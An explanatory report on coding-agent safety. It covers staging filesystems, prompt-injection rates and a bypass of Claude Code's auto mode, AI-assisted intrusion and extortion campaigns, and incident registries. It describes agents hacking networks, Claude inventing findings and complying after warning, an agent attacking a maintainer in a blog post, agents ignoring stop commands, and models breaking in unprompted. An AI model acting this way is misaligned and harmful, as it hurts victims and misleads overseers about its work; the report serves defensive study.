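Command filters and approval prompts both require a decision before anyone knows what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the disk, so that the agent and the user can decide after the command has run wherever possible.

- **Staging.** YoloFS keeps the agent's changes in a separate area. To the agent they look like real changes, but the user's own files stay as they were until the user reviews the result and accepts it. The agent cannot accept its own changes.
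- **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS saves the current state and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier state if the list looks wrong.
- **Progressive permission.** Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS pauses an attempt to open a sensitive file and asks the user about that file. The user can turn the answer into a rule, which then applies to every command that touches the file.

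Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious component from the internet. During the build, the component tries to read the user's SSH key and change the command-line settings. YoloFS holds the read until the user answers, and it stages the settings change. The agent sees both attempts in the build report and can go back to the previous snapshot and choose another component.

To test this, Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks and judged the changes to be normal in the other three. In one of those three, a script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for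 an ordinary part of deployment. YoloFS had still only staged the changes, so a user could have rejected them.

The other harnesses did not reliably prevent the damage either. Copilot allowed it in ten tasks and Gemini CLI in nine. Codex's sandbox blocked every command, but Codex then requested approval to run the command outside the sandbox. The request did not show what the command would destroy.

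A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without. With YoloFS, the user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so users answer about as many prompts with YoloFS as with Codex, but they learn more from each one.

These results are promising, but the damage was unusually easy to spot. The projects in the first test had between 10 and 41 lines of code, and a missing file stands out in a folder that small. A real session may change hundreds of files, and a tired user may accept the final list as readily as any other prompt. A program answered the prompts in the study, so the results can't show how carefully people would review the changes.

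YoloFS also protects only local files, so it would not have held back the request to a cloud service that deleted PocketOS's storage volume. In the tests, the agent needed no permission for files inside the project. It could therefore have read any keys stored there, and an attacker with an outbound channel could have received them.

Another way to reduce prompts is to have a separate model check each tool call and involve the user only when it judges that a call breaks a rule. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 24 such models on synthetic tool calls. Given a one-sentence definition of each rule, Jev, one of the models, caught 89.3% of the hazards but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. When Beno added examples of what each rule did and did not cover, Jev caught 98.2% of the hazards and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions.

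Beno works for Agent Approve, which makes a product of this type, and GPT-6 wrote the test cases. The models judged the text of the call, as a filter does, so a destructive script with a harmless-sounding name could still get past them. Beno does not claim that they would withstand deliberate deception.

### How often current models give in to planted instructions

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports the results in unusual detail. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking turned on.

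| Setting | Attempts allowed | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios | Anthropic, with an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario | Anthropic, with the same tool |
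| Browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | No successes | Anthropic, with attacks by professional testers |

In the first two settings, the safeguards are probes that check each tool's output for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic calls this combination auto mode.

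Opus 5 is a large improvement on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, against which 7.03% of the coding attempts and 31.5% of the browser attempts succeeded when it had no safeguards. The zero in the last row doesn't rule out a small failure rate, so The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws a bold conclusion from it. Even if the 129 scenarios tested were a random sample of real attacks, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as about 2%, at the 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, and a new type of attack could do better than any of them.

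Other companies' figures are hard to compare with these. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported that the model resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, but this overall percentage doesn't separate browsing from coding. VentureBeat had pointed out in June that only Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 separated the two.

Anthropic compared several models on Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,130 fixed attacks. It reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some.

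Gray Swan has since begun publishing results that it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance of compromise within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that anyone can run, did worst, at 94.3%. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and a company that runs an open model itself has to supply its own safeguards.

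### Why a low rate still matters over many attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independent of the other attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Opus 5 in the coding test without safeguards, p is 0.56% and n is 200, which gives 1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰, or about 67%.

The measured result was much lower, with the attacker succeeding at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about 33%. The attempts were evidently not independent, since the attacker succeeded repeatedly in some scenarios and never in most. Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show the same pattern. The Decoder reported that strong attacks on it worked 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The formula is fairly close for ten attempts, at 38%, but far too high for 100, at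 99%.

The formula overstates the danger from a persistent attacker, but the success rate per attempt understates it by much more. That rate was only 0.56%, yet at least one attack succeeded in a third of the scenarios.

An attack that rarely works can also succeed several times if many agents read the same text. If 10,000 agents visit a page and 0.18% of them obey its hidden instruction, the attacker can expect 18 successes. This estimate doesn't require the agents' responses to be independent, but it does assume that the page works as well as the attacks in the test. Anthropic wrote of an earlier browser agent that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk."

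Anthropic describes its tests as generous to the attacker, because a real attacker seldom knows the exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. This is true of an attack on a stranger's inbox, but less so when the attacker can practice in private, as Zenity's researchers did on their own copy of Comet, or when a GitHub project runs an agent on every new issue.

### Training the model or limiting what it can do

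In the browser test, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the success rate from 31.5% to 3.70%, while turning on auto mode with Opus 4.8 cut it to 0.08%. The comparison is rough, but in this test, adding protection around the weaker model lowered the rate more than switching to the stronger model alone.

But auto mode relies on trained classifiers, and an attacker can look for something they don't recognize. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attack. Rehberger then tried his own attack, which never told the model to do anything harmful, and it succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. A fixed set of tests mainly measures resistance to the attacks its makers thought of.

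Developers try to keep up by automating the search for new attacks, as OpenAI did for Atlas. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a later attacking model, which OpenAI built partly because its latest models had already reached top scores on the commonly used tests. Automating the search is probably the best way to improve training, but it only makes failure less likely.

Some limits don't depend on a model's judgment. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists three that Google applies around Gemini: asking the user for confirmation, sanitizing URLs, and restricting which tools the agent may use in sequence. Google can change these through a configuration update, which is faster than retraining a model. The block that finally stopped Comet from opening local files was also of this type, but Zenity bypassed its first version, which shows that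 the person writing such a rule can overlook a case.

Fixed limits can't replace training, because an agent must have some powers to be useful. If its job is to answer email, no rule about tools will stop it from sending a misleading reply to someone it is allowed to write to. But training against prompt injection doesn't help a user whose agent deletes the wrong folder when no attacker is involved, and wrong actions appear in 130 of the 290 reports. A limit on what the agent can permanently delete would help that user as well as the victim of an attack.

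## Agents used by attackers for intrusion and extortion

The controls discussed so far protect the person running an agent or that person's employer. They don't help when the person running the agent is the attacker, who can approve every command and turn off any control that interferes. Between August 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic, Amazon and the security company Gambit Security described four operations in which people used AI models to break into other organizations.

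### Why these cases need different evidence

When attackers run the agent themselves, an investigator has to establish that someone broke into a real organization, who did it, and how much of the work the agent did. Nakibly and Babo reran a hijacked agent without the planted text, but that test is of little use here because nobody doubts that a coding agent can scan a network if told to.

One party rarely has all the evidence of how an attacker used an agent. A victim's logs may show that someone used a stolen password and copied a database, but an agent's commands look much the same in those logs as a person's. The model's provider has the operator's prompts and the agent's tool calls, but sees the victim's network only through the output returned to the model. An investigator who gains access to the attacker's own server may find scripts, notes and stolen files.

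### Data extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money not to publish it. The operation, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, potentially affected at least 17 unnamed organizations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

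The operator wrote his preferred methods and criteria for choosing targets into CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code reads as standing guidance. The agent scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the servers through which staff connect to an office network from outside. Once inside a network, it collected credentials and looked for important systems. It also rewrote an existing hacking tool so that antivirus software would be less likely to recognize it. Anthropic says the agent made some decisions itself, such as how to get into a network and which data to take.

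Ransomware gangs usually encrypt a victim's files, but this operator only threatened to publish them. The agent read the stolen financial records to work out how much a victim could pay. It then wrote ransom notes citing the victim's financial figures, number of employees and industry regulations. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic says elsewhere in its report that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. The agent also drew up "profit plans" with alternatives, such as selling the data or blackmailing the individuals named in it. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

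Anthropic's descriptions of the agent's independence differ. OODAloop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the same case. The agent could have done technical work at every stage under the operator's direction, but Klein's phrase suggests more autonomy than that.

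Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity, added another detection method, and gave technical indicators to partners. The case counts as realized harm, although the public evidence comes from one company. The ransom note and other documents reproduced in the report are simulations, so outsiders can't examine what the agent wrote.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

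In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic described the operation that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

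The operators had built a framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the work into small tasks for several instances of Claude, which used mostly open-source security tools through MCP servers. The instances mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials, and sorted the data by its intelligence value. They recorded their progress in files, so an operator could resume a campaign days later or hand it to a colleague.

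The framework stopped for human approval before attacking a network it had mapped, before using stolen credentials to move further into it, and before taking the final selection of data. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

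Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors also complicate the investigation, because an agent's report of a successful break-in doesn't prove that one occurred. Anthropic says it validated the handful of intrusions but doesn't explain how.

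Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It then expanded its detection of cyberattacks and began developing systems to spot autonomous attacks early.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Many security practitioners objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that other organizations can look for in their own systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists these indicators among the standard contents of threat intelligence. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according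 to a copy of its article on Digitpatrox.

Anthropic said it had shared information with affected organizations, authorities and industry partners, so indicators of compromise may exist that the public hasn't seen. Publishing them might have done little to help detection, because the group relied on tools that legitimate security testers also use. But even a few network addresses would have let other companies check whether the same group had contacted them, and given outsiders something to verify.

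The attribution to China is also hard to check. SC Media noted that Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in it without explaining its method, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated it at the time. The same article estimated the success rate at roughly 10% to 17%, taking "a handful" to mean three to five of the 30 targets. It said such a low rate could mean either that the defenses had worked or that the AI-driven approach had serious limitations.

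Others doubted how autonomous the attack was, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Anthropic says it based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it doesn't define a unit of tactical work. Counting operations can exaggerate a machine's autonomy, since an ordinary network scanner also performs nearly all the operations in a scan and nobody would call it an autonomous attacker. Anthropic argues that peak rates of several operations per second prove that the operators weren't simply asking Claude for help. Such rates show automation, but not how many of the important decisions the model made. The exploits Claude wrote and the databases it sorted are better evidence of that, but outsiders have not seen them.

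Some of the criticism was about the motive for the report. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had reacted to the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun worked for a competitor, and his remark is not evidence about whether the intrusions happened.

Congress took the report seriously but did not adopt its strongest language. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified on December 17. The hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), lists three other witnesses, from Google, the encryption company Quantum XChange and an investment firm. No witness represented an intelligence agency, so the hearing was unlikely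 to provide the corroboration critics had asked for.

Some outside experts accepted Anthropic's account. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, written for the security training organization SANS, Lee treats the campaign as real and largely autonomous. He describes about 30 "US targets", but Anthropic wrote that the targets were in several countries. His article discusses the testimony rather than reporting a separate investigation.

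The operation probably took place, since Anthropic would have little to gain from inventing a misuse of its own product that it also had to report to the authorities. The 80% to 90% figure is much less certain. Later evidence from Mexico shows that Claude could do this kind of work, but it doesn't verify what Claude did for GTG-1002.

### FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries

In two cases from early 2026, the evidence comes from outside the companies whose models the attackers used. Amazon reported the first case on February 20, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026). According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably after money, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls between January 11 and February 18. These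 firewalls control the traffic between an organization's network and the internet.

Amazon's investigators found a server where the attacker kept his tools. He had left other files on it without encryption or access restrictions, including AI-generated attack plans, source code and victims' data, so the investigators could read his notes on what had worked. Amazon published two network addresses and the dates it had seen them, but warned that such indicators had limited value because the attacker used common open-source tools.

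The attacker scanned the internet for FortiGate devices whose management page was open to anyone and tried commonly reused passwords, which worked where the owner hadn't required a second login factor. He didn't need a flaw in FortiGate. The devices' configuration files contained more passwords and a description of the network behind them. In the confirmed cases, he then stole an organization's complete database of account credentials. He also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before deploying ransomware, but Amazon doesn't report that he deployed any.

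The attacker used models from at least two commercial providers, which Amazon does not name. The models wrote his scripts and produced step-by-step attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. Once, he gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked how to reach systems he had not been able to enter. Amazon does not describe a model directly running commands on victims' networks, so the AI served more as a programmer and adviser than as an agent. Some of the evidence that AI wrote the code comes from its style, such as comments that only repeat a function's name. This would be weak evidence on its own, but the attack plans support the same conclusion.

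The plans were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a network did not match them. His notes record attacks that failed because the owner had patched the software, closed the port or used a different operating system. He could not debug failed attacks and usually moved on to easier targets. In his final assessment of one confirmed victim, he described important systems as "well-protected".

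### Government systems in Mexico

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found a record of another attacker's conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes the material as publicly available evidence, and Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) says it came from servers the attacker controlled. Gambit therefore had both the conversations and the files they had produced, which is more evidence than Anthropic published about GTG-1002.

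According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026), the attacker compromised at least nine Mexican public bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and stole 150 gigabytes of data containing 195 million citizen records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the records can't each belong to a different resident. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* names the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several state governments among the victims, and reports that the attacker exploited at least 20 security flaws.

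According to an article quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. The model therefore acted as an agent in this case. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, which gives the claims some support.

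The attacker also used OpenAI's models, and published accounts disagree about which model did what. Curtis Simpson of Gambit said "it" had produced thousands of reports identifying which systems the operator should attack next. Security Boulevard takes him to mean ChatGPT, but Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* includes the remark in a passage that seems to be about Claude. Gambit also had a commercial interest in publicity, since it had announced $61 million in funding the week before.

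Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to examine the intrusion at one victim, a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, mostly AI-generated attack scripts. In these files, Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's models mainly analyzed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. The files came from Gambit's investigation, so Dragos provides a second reading of the evidence but not a separate source.

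The attacker had already entered the utility's office network and apparently shown no interest in its industrial equipment. While mapping the network, Claude found a server connecting the office systems to the industrial ones and identified it as a valuable target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems. The theft from the office network counts as realized harm, and the attempt on the water system only as an attack attempt.

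| Case | What the investigator could see | What the investigator could not establish, or did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 extortion | Anthropic: the operator's use of Claude | Names of victims, whether anyone paid |
| GTG-1002 espionage | Anthropic: the operators' use of Claude | Public indicators, method of attribution, how it measured autonomy |
| FortiGate | Amazon: the attacker's tools, plans, notes and victim data | The attacker's identity, the names of the AI providers |
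| Mexico | Gambit and Dragos: conversations with Claude, scripts and other recovered files | The attacker's identity |

### What the AI changed

The evidence that AI helps attackers is strongest for speed. Dragos found that Claude took a program for controlling compromised machines from a basic version to one fit for regular use within two days. Claude also wrote a 17,000-line script with 49 modules for exploring networks and stealing credentials, and revised it as parts failed. Dragos estimates that such work would traditionally take days or weeks and that the attacker got it in hours. Nobody has measured how long the same attacker would have needed without AI, so the comparison is an expert judgment, but the dated files show how quickly the tools changed.

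Faster work also let one person handle more victims. Klein said of the August extortion case that a single individual could now do what might have required a team. The number of targets alone isn't evidence of this, because criminals could scan the whole internet for weak passwords long before language models existed, and the 600 FortiGate devices were vulnerable to such scans. Reading hundreds of stolen documents and writing separate ransom notes used to take more of a person's time with each additional victim, so automating that work probably increased the scale of the extortion more than the scanning did.

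The cases give mixed evidence on whether AI can replace an attacker's skill. Amazon rated the FortiGate attacker's ability as low to medium, yet he got much further into some networks than that would suggest. The Monterrey attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial systems, but Claude supplied enough to find one and try to get in. Both attackers failed against targets with fairly ordinary protection. The GTG-1002 case doesn't show that AI replaces skill, because its operators were well resourced and had built their own framework. Anthropic nevertheless concludes from it that less experienced groups can now potentially mount attacks of this kind. The FortiGate and Mexican cases support a weaker claim, that AI helps an unskilled attacker do more to poorly protected targets.

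None of the investigators reports a fundamentally new method of attack. GTG-1002 relied on standard tools, Amazon traced the FortiGate break-ins to weak passwords, and Dragos found only adaptations of publicly known techniques at the water utility. Dragos also says it has not observed AI agents autonomously compromising and disrupting industrial infrastructure. Familiar defenses therefore still work, particularly a second login factor and prompt patching. Dragos adds that prevention is not enough, because faster attackers give defenders less time between the first break-in and an attempt on the important systems. Dragos has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells monitoring for industrial networks, but its timeline supports the point. Claude identified the industrial connection within hours of gaining access to the office network.

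The agents' failures in these cases are a poor guide to what newer models can do. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test without anyone telling them to, as described above. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers continued misuse by suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and commercial spyware vendors.

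## How incidents become public, and what the counts can show

The public learns about an agent incident only if somebody chooses to publish it. Researchers, vendors, victims, AI companies and journalists publish incidents for different reasons, and each leaves out different cases. Several groups have counted the published cases, with totals ranging from 44 to almost 700, but none of these totals shows how often agents fail.

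The Agent Incident Registry, the source of the evidence grades used above, is a good example because it explains how the incidents were counted and which conclusions the numbers cannot support.

### How the registry counts

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, threat reports, academic papers, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates that became public between 2022 and September 5, 2026. They compared identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and titles to find duplicates, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging the duplicates left 487 records.

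A record can cover an event, a campaign or a vulnerability, however many articles or victims it has, so the whole ClawHavoc campaign counts as one record, as does the deletion of one user's files. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about harm.

Each record needs at least one web page that the curators could retrieve and an exact quotation from it that establishes the event. Another 52 leads failed this test, and none of the statistics include them. The test shows that a source made a claim, but not that the claim is true. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't show how often two people working independently would have agreed.

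| How the case came to light | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

### Why the 38% does not measure risk

None of the four classes has a share close to 38%. The first two together have 179 cases of realized harm in 202 records, or 88.6%. The last two have 5 in 285, or 1.8%. The overall figure is an average of these, weighted by the number of records:

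(202/487) × 88.6% + (285/487) × 1.8% ≈ 38%

The overall share of harm depends heavily on how many findings researchers publish. If they had published twice as many, with the same small share of harm, the overall share would be 24%. If they had published half as many, it would be 53%. The number of attacks and accidents outside research would be unchanged in both cases.

The 487 records also include 44 about autonomous machines that don't use generative AI, and 43 of those involved harm. In other records, the AI system was the target, or a person acted on its output. Kumar and colleagues therefore also report a figure for only the records in which a generative AI agent itself acted. Of these 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realized harm.

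The 24% share of records with realized harm depends on a few prolific publishers. The largest source, Rehberger's site Embrace The Red, accounts for 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Without it, the share rises to 31%. The ten largest sources together supplied just over half of the records but only 14 of the 81 with realized harm. Without those ten, the share rises to 40%, or 67 of 166 records. The 40% is no more accurate than the 24%, because leaving out the most productive researchers is also an arbitrary choice.

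The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. At first sight, it seems to show that agents with more autonomy do more harm.

| Autonomy in the event | Records | Attacks in the wild and no-attacker failures | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Needs approval for important actions | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 54% |

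The last two columns rise together. Records about assistants come mostly from researchers, whose findings rarely involve harm, while more than half of those about fully autonomous systems come from real attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of classes, the shares of realized harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend. These records therefore can't establish that more autonomy leads to more harm, though it may well do so.

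### What the registry leaves out

The 81 harmful cases cannot be turned into a failure rate, because no public source gives a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out.

The registry is also missing most attacks that a control stopped, because few people publish accounts of failed attacks. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources have no information on how any control performed. The registry therefore can't show whether agents in sandboxes did less damage than other agents.

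Some breaches never become public, and the 115 duplicates can't reliably show how many. Biologists can estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals in two rounds and counting how many turn up in both, but that method requires roughly independent samples. Incident databases and journalists often take cases from each other. An incident that its victim kept quiet would probably be absent from all 17 kinds of source.

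Kumar and colleagues searched in English and found some foreign cases only through English summaries. They didn't record the country or language of each case, so they can't say how large the resulting gap in coverage is.

The curators' employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in making agents look dangerous. The paper argues against the most alarming uses of its own figures, but that interest could still influence which cases the curators looked for and how they labeled them. They plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running in September.

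The registry is more useful for checking what safety tests cover. Each of the 1,054 tests in InjecAgent, a test set for agents, puts an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a production database during an ordinary task. The registry has 92 records of failures that involved no attacker.

### Researchers, bug bounties and CVE numbers

Security researchers supplied most of the registry's records. They tend to test well-known products and publish the attacks that succeed. Many work for companies that sell protection against those attacks, but a demonstrated attack is still good evidence that a flaw exists.

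A vendor's rules affect what researchers report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. About 40% ran a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI risks.

When bug bounty policies mention prompt injection, they usually put it in scope, as in 10 of the 14 mentions that Piao and colleagues found. Jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules, are excluded more often, with 8 of 11 mentions putting them out of scope. Google's reasons included that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Most of the 264 companies don't mention prompt injection at all, which is a larger problem because researchers can't know in advance whether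 those companies will accept a report.

Even a vendor with a detailed policy can apply it wrongly, as Anthropic at first did with Rehberger's report on Claude. A researcher whose report is mishandled may publish the flaw anyway or drop it, and a dropped finding never reaches a registry. Piao and colleagues also found ten vendors with private programs, whose scope only invited researchers can see. Their data end in August 2025, and vendors were changing these policies often, so the percentages may already be out of date.

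CVE numbers are a poor basis for counting too. They suit software flaws such as Cursor's handling of its configuration file, but not a model's tendency to delete the wrong folder. Vendors also differ in what they treat as a flaw, as Microsoft and GitHub did when planted text made Copilot run commands. A vendor with many CVEs may be more open about its flaws than its competitors are.

### Victims, AI companies and the press

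Victims can publish within hours, but they may not know how the incident will end, as with Crane's first post about PocketOS. People are also more likely to post about a dramatic deletion than about a leak, and employees may not be allowed to post about their company's systems.

AI companies see misuse that their customers and the public do not. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such a report includes only misuse that the company detected and chose to describe. An attacker who runs an open model on his own computer won't appear in it. The dispute over GTG-1002 also showed how little outsiders can check when the company publishes few technical details.

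Press coverage makes incidents look more numerous than they are when several reports describe the same one. Krawczyk and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of AI, had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Counting reports as incidents would therefore give a total about four times too high. The database records the basic facts of nearly every incident, but its optional fields, such as the attacker's intent and the type of failure, are often empty, so searching those fields for prompt injection could miss many relevant cases.

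### How a university prototype became "AI-powered ransomware"

On August 27, 2025, ESET (2025), a security company, announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program contained prewritten prompts for a freely available language model, which generated scripts that could run on Windows, Linux and macOS. The program determined whether to copy or encrypt the victim's files.

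PromptLock was a prototype from a research group at New York University. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the group uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and ESET found it there without knowing where it came from. ESET learned of its origin two days after announcing the discovery, according to *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, published by NYU's Tandon School of Engineering.

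On September 3, ESET added a note to its blog post, saying the researchers' study supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. ESET still called the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. The Hacker News (2025) also updated its article.

PromptLock was a demonstration, and ESET's original announcement already described it as a proof of concept. But in the headline, ESET called it "the first AI-powered ransomware" and did not mention that it had no victims. A reader who saw only the headline could reasonably have recorded an attack attempt or even realized harm.

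The mistake was easy to make because the origin of a file on VirusTotal is often unclear. A victim might upload one to find out what it is, a criminal to see whether antivirus programs recognize it, or a researcher to test a prototype. The code alone may not show which. Evidence of a victim would have been more informative, but ESET had none. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), its incident monitor's entry on the case, correctly noted that PromptLock had caused no actual harm.

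### The study behind the "nearly 700 cases"

In March 2026, news spread of a study that had found nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions or deceiving people. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) wrote the study, *Scheming in the wild*, for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organization in London, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. They wanted a source that depended less on news coverage, which favors stories that are new, emotional or obviously harmful.

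The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the user or developer. Its count also includes "scheming-related" behavior, in which an agent may have acted against the user's wishes without hiding anything. Examples include the deleted drive in the Antigravity case, the Kiro outage at AWS, and an OpenClaw agent that ignored commands to stop deleting email. The paper concedes that poor understanding of instructions might explain the database deletions and the outage better than scheming does.

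The study began with 3,391,950 posts on X from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026. Each mentioned AI along with a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. An inexpensive model narrowed these to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. After posts about the same event were merged, the 895 posts that scored 5 or higher yielded 698 incidents.

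Of those incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum for inclusion. A score of 5 means the evidence makes scheming or related behavior more likely than an ordinary error, but the evidence may be partial, the behavior may be minor, or the post's credibility may be doubtful. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

In the incident with 8 points, an agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him and accusing him of "gatekeeping." The agent's owner later published its instructions, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found nothing in them that explicitly called for this behavior. Shambaugh wrote about the incident himself, so it is much better supported than most of the others, which depend on a single post.

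Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Opus's agreement with their combined ratings was 0.77. That is a good result, but the researchers had used the same 52 posts to choose Opus from nine models, which makes its score look somewhat better than it would on new posts.

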